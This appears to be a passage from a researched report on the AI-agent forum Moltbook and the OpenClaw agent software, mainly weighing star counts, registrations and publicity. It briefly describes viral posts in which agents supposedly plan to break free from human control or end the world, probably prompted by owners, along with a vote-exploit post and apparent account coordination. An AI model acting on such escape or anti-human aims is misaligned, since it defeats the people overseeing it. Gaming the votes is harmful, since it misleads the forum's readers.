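Some of the highest-scoring posts also came from suspicious accounts. Zhang and colleagues list four top posts with scores between about 586,000 and 731,000, including "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" by EnronEnjoyer. Their data contains only 27,269 agents, and another post from those days included code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system, so the scores probably don't reflect real popularity. Three of the four accounts that wrote these posts (EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan) are also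 among the four that made 32.4% of the comments in Li's first ten days of data.

Li argues that one person ran those four accounts. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and nearly all their comments with a usable timestamp came on February 5. Unrelated scripts watching the same feed could also produce short gaps, and the accounts' comments were more varied than usual, which Li admits counts against a single operator. Still, the sudden start and stop in the accounts' activity suggest coordination. Timing is more useful for detecting coordination than for judging one agent at a time.

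Steinberger said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Moltbook was art and "the finest slop", and that he had stayed up an extra hour to read it. He thought the posts varied because owners give their OpenClaw agents such different personalities, and that posts from plain ChatGPT or Claude Code would have been much more alike. He also said that nobody knows how much the agents did autonomously and how much came from people who thought it would be funny to have an agent write about its plan for the end of the world.

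Fridman was more certain, and believed that people had prompted most of the dramatic posts so that they could put screenshots on X and go viral. This is plausible, since an owner could gain attention from a frightening post and an agent had no such motive, but the motive doesn't show which posts people prompted. Owners may be able to find out from the session logs that OpenClaw keeps on their machines, which could show whether a post followed a message from the owner or a wake-up from the timer.

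## Did OpenClaw and Moltbook make each other popular?

OpenClaw clearly helped make Moltbook popular, because it gave the forum thousands of possible members on the day it opened. Moltbook probably helped OpenClaw too, but much less. OpenClaw's first big surge came before Moltbook existed, and its growth seems to have been already slowing the weekend the forum became famous.

Most accounts measure OpenClaw's popularity by its GitHub stars and Moltbook's by the number of registered agents shown on its homepage. Neither number is a good measure of use. Griffiths, in *OpenClaw Just Passed React*, describes a star as the easiest way on the internet to say "I noticed this", and admits to starring projects she has never opened.

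### The figures side by side

Nobody seems to have published a full daily count of OpenClaw's GitHub stars for late January, so a timeline has to rely on totals that people noted at the time. TechCrunch's early figure appears in Ground News' *Everything you need to know about viral personal AI assistant Clawdbot*. The count for Moltbook's launch day comes from Edwards (2026), *Viral AI assistant Moltbot rapidly gains popularity but poses security risks*. The February figures come from Roytburg (2026), *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, and a short post by Willison (2026). Griffiths read her March figure directly from GitHub's interface. The later totals come from Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), *ASTELD* (not the Li who studied posting times), and Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026).

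| Date in 2026 | OpenClaw's stars | Source for the stars | Agents registered on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 or 28 | 44,200 | Ground News | |
| January 28 | 69,000 | Edwards | Launch day |
| January 30 | 114,000 | Willison | 32,912 |
| Early February | 145,000 | Roytburg | 1.5 million |
| Before mid-February | 175,000 to 180,000 | Lex Fridman Podcast | |
| February 15 | 196,000 | Willison | |
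| March 2 | 247,191 | Griffiths | |
| March 3 | 250,829 | Li and colleagues | 2,852,409 |
| March 24 | 335,000 | Li and colleagues | |
| May 19 | 372,800 | Star History | |
| June 6 | | | 2,895,874 |

According to press counts, OpenClaw gained roughly 25,000 stars in the day or so before Moltbook's launch and about 22,500 a day in the two days after it, so OpenClaw was already growing about as fast before Moltbook launched. BestHub's *When OpenClaw Overtook React* similarly gives 25,310 new stars for January 26 alone, but it is not very reliable, since it also equates 710 stars an hour with 1,667 a day instead of about 17,000.

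Li and colleagues instead date the takeoff to January 29 and describe most of January as nearly flat, which can't be right if the project had 69,000 stars the day before. They count 60,000 new stars from January 29 to February 2, which is plausible, but then seem to treat that number as the project's total. This would explain why they report that OpenClaw gained 6,600 stars a day for the rest of February. Starting from 145,000 stars, the average is about 3,650 a day.

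Their 60,000 new stars still suggest that OpenClaw reached 145,000 on about February 2. If so, it gained around 10,000 stars a day after January 30, less than half its earlier rate. Over the same weekend, Moltbook's registrations grew more than 45-fold. Moltbook may have kept OpenClaw's growth from falling faster, but it did not set off a second surge as large as the first.

### What OpenClaw gave Moltbook

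Schlicht used OpenClaw to build the forum. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he ran it on a Mac mini bought for the project and named his agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He described the site he wanted, and he and the agent soon had a working version.

OpenClaw's greater contribution was its users. People usually have little reason to join or return to a new social network until others are there. Moltbook opened when tens of thousands of people had just taken an interest in OpenClaw, and many who had installed it were looking for things to do with it. They could sign their agents up with one message, and OpenClaw's timer brought the agents back. Two days after the launch, the site had 22,046 comments.

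Steinberger played down his part in Moltbook on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said his technology had made it "a lot simpler", but that anyone could have created the site and used Claude Code or other tools to fill it with content. He was responding to people who had begged him to shut Moltbook down, though it was not his site.

He is right about the technology, since somebody could have written a script to make Claude Code visit Moltbook every few hours. But that would have produced a forum of one person's bots. OpenClaw brought in thousands of owners who had each set up their own agent. Without them, the site would probably have been a much smaller curiosity.

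### What else made Moltbook famous

OpenClaw's popularity can't explain Moltbook's jump to 1.5 million registrations, however. OpenClaw gained only about 31,000 stars between January 30 and early February, while Moltbook added almost 1.47 million agents. Even in April, Li and colleagues put the number of running copies of OpenClaw at just over 500,000, about a sixth of Moltbook's registrations at the time.

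Most of the registered agents were not active members. The leaked database listed only about 17,000 owners for the first 1.5 million agents. Platformer reported that these agents had written just over 124,000 posts in total, so more than nine in ten had never posted, although some may have commented. By June 6, Moltbook listed 206,839 agents as human-verified, or 7.1% of the total. That total is cumulative, so it does not fall when an owner loses interest.

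Moltbook owed its fame more to the people watching than to the agents. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Platformer notes that the screenshots he was quoting turned out to be fake. Karpathy later called the site a dumpster fire and warned people not to run the software on their computers. Elon Musk said it was the very early stages of the singularity, the point at which AI progress is supposed to escape human control. Remarks like these brought in readers who had no agent and no interest in installing one.

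A cryptocurrency token called MOLT also drew attention to the forum. It launched alongside Moltbook and rose by more than 1,800% within 24 hours. The rise accelerated after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on X. Anyone holding MOLT had a reason to promote the forum, and perhaps to register agents so that it looked busier.

The MOLT token and Moltbook's popularity must have fed each other, since speculators bought the token because people were already talking about Moltbook. Andreessen's follow is easier to connect with the price of MOLT than with the number of agents. Neither the token nor the follow can account for OpenClaw's first surge.

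### What Moltbook gave OpenClaw

Moltbook's homepage had a link to OpenClaw for visitors without an agent. In Willison's screenshot from January 30, a line below the joining instructions reads "Don't have an AI agent?" and links to openclaw.ai. Curious visitors who wanted to take part would naturally have followed the link.

The forum also gave journalists a reason to write about OpenClaw again. On January 29, Platformer's columnist published a review in which he gave up on the agent, then still called Moltbot. Four days later he wrote about it again because of Moltbook. Roytburg writes in Fortune that OpenClaw's autonomy "gained popularity with the launch of Moltbook".

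Some of this publicity was negative. In the second column, Platformer advised nearly all its readers not to install OpenClaw or connect it to Moltbook. Bad publicity can still lead people to star the project, and Griffiths thinks people take up OpenClaw because they are "curious, excited, or a little scared". But a frightened reader may star it and never install it, so Moltbook may well have increased OpenClaw's fame more than its use.

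When Steinberger announced the name OpenClaw on January 30, he wrote on OpenClaw's blog that the project had drawn 2 million visitors in a week. Roytburg repeats the number in February, as does Adela (2026), in *Star History Monthly Feb 2026*. The number is weaker evidence of Moltbook's effect than it might seem. If Steinberger meant the week that was just ending, Moltbook had existed for at most three of those seven days, and his post does not mention the forum.

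### Other reasons for OpenClaw's growth

OpenClaw had plenty of publicity besides Moltbook. Steinberger told Fridman that the project began to gain momentum on January 1, when he put his own agent on its public Discord server and an influencer started making videos about it. *Agents Unleashed* connects the takeoff in late January with a post on Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. According to TechRadar's *Moltbot briefly becomes the internet’s favorite AI chatbot after chaotic rebrand*, the agent had tens of thousands of stars and the praise of prominent researchers and investors before Anthropic complained about its name.

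The renamings then became news themselves. Their effect is especially hard to separate from Moltbook's, because the forum opened the day after the first renaming and reached the general press on the day of the second.

OpenClaw got more publicity in February. The company AI.com bought a Super Bowl commercial, and its founder described the product as an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Willison thought it looked like vaporware, since visitors to the site could only reserve a username. A week later, news broke that Steinberger was joining OpenAI. He had also put a chart of OpenClaw's stars in the project's README, so its fast growth helped advertise it.

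In March, OpenClaw became a craze in China. Tencent and other Chinese companies offered services based on it, and several local governments announced plans to build an industry around it, even as national authorities restricted its use in state agencies and banks. Li and colleagues attribute a new acceleration to this "lobster craze" and report that traffic from China rose by 1,436% in a month.

China probably contributed much of the March growth, but not all of it. In the same figures, traffic rose by 1,259% from Canada and by 992% from Germany, and China accounted for only about 12% of the total. OpenClaw's growth also accelerated only modestly, from about 3,400 stars a day in the second half of February to 4,000 a day from March 2 to March 24.

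Moltbook is very unlikely to have caused OpenClaw's growth in March, because Moltbook's own growth had almost stopped. Its registrations rose by 43,465, or 1.5%, from March 3 to June 6, while OpenClaw gained about 122,000 stars between March 3 and May 19. The number of verified agents may have risen faster than registrations, but there was clearly no second rush to Moltbook comparable to OpenClaw's.

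Work on the software also peaked after Moltbook's boom. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) shows that the bug reports, requests and code contributions people sent to the project peaked in March, with 11,211 issues and 16,859 proposed code changes. Commits, the changes saved in the project's history, kept rising until May. People also published far more skills in the spring than in the winter, and 63% of those on ClawHub in June dated from March and April.

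### What would show cause and effect

The best evidence would be openclaw.ai's traffic records, which could show how many visitors came from moltbook.com and how many of them went on to the installation page. Steinberger does not seem to have published these records. They also would not identify people who read about Moltbook in a newspaper and then searched for OpenClaw.

A daily count of stars would also help if it showed a clear break from the earlier trend. But a jump on January 28 could be a delayed effect of the first renaming, and a jump on January 30 could come from the second. Moltbook's shutdown in the first days of February might offer a cleaner test. If the homepage also went down, its link to OpenClaw stopped working for about two days. If visits to openclaw.ai fell during that time and recovered when Moltbook returned, that would be good evidence that the link mattered.

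To estimate how many users OpenClaw brought to Moltbook, Moltbook could compare the date each owner installed OpenClaw with the date their agent joined the forum. OpenClaw brought the owners who already had an agent before January 28. Those who installed OpenClaw the same day their agent joined probably installed it because of Moltbook.

### How the two projects parted

In early February, OpenAI's Sam Altman said at a Cisco conference that Moltbook might be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not. He was not neutral, since he hired Steinberger less than two weeks later and may already have been talking to him about a job.

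Steinberger announced on February 14 that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would take over the project. Roytburg reports that Steinberger had been losing up to $10,000 a month on running costs and that Zuckerberg had also approached him personally. Steinberger chose OpenAI for access to its "latest toys". The foundation is meant to keep OpenClaw independent and open source, although OpenAI supports it financially.

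Meta did not hire Steinberger, but it bought Moltbook on March 10 for an undisclosed price. Schlicht's team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division. A spokesperson said the purchase would lead to "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had recently said he did not find Moltbook particularly interesting, so the company may have wanted the team more than the forum.

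So far, Altman's prediction looks about right. OpenClaw's explosive growth is over too. Star History recorded only 259 new stars in the week of May 19 (a Tuesday, so the count may not cover a full week), and commits fell from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June. But people are still developing it. The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on August 30, with faster installation, a redesigned interface and cloud sessions that several people can share. The sandbox, which keeps untrusted code away from the rest of the computer, is still off by default.

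Moltbook is still running under Meta's ownership, and researchers collected new posts from it until at least October 6. Meta does not seem to have announced any product based on it or any new way of joining. In June, the site still listed human-verified agents separately from other registrations, so owners evidently still had to vouch for their agents in some form. It is unclear whether an OpenClaw agent can still join from a single message and return on the same timer as in the spring.
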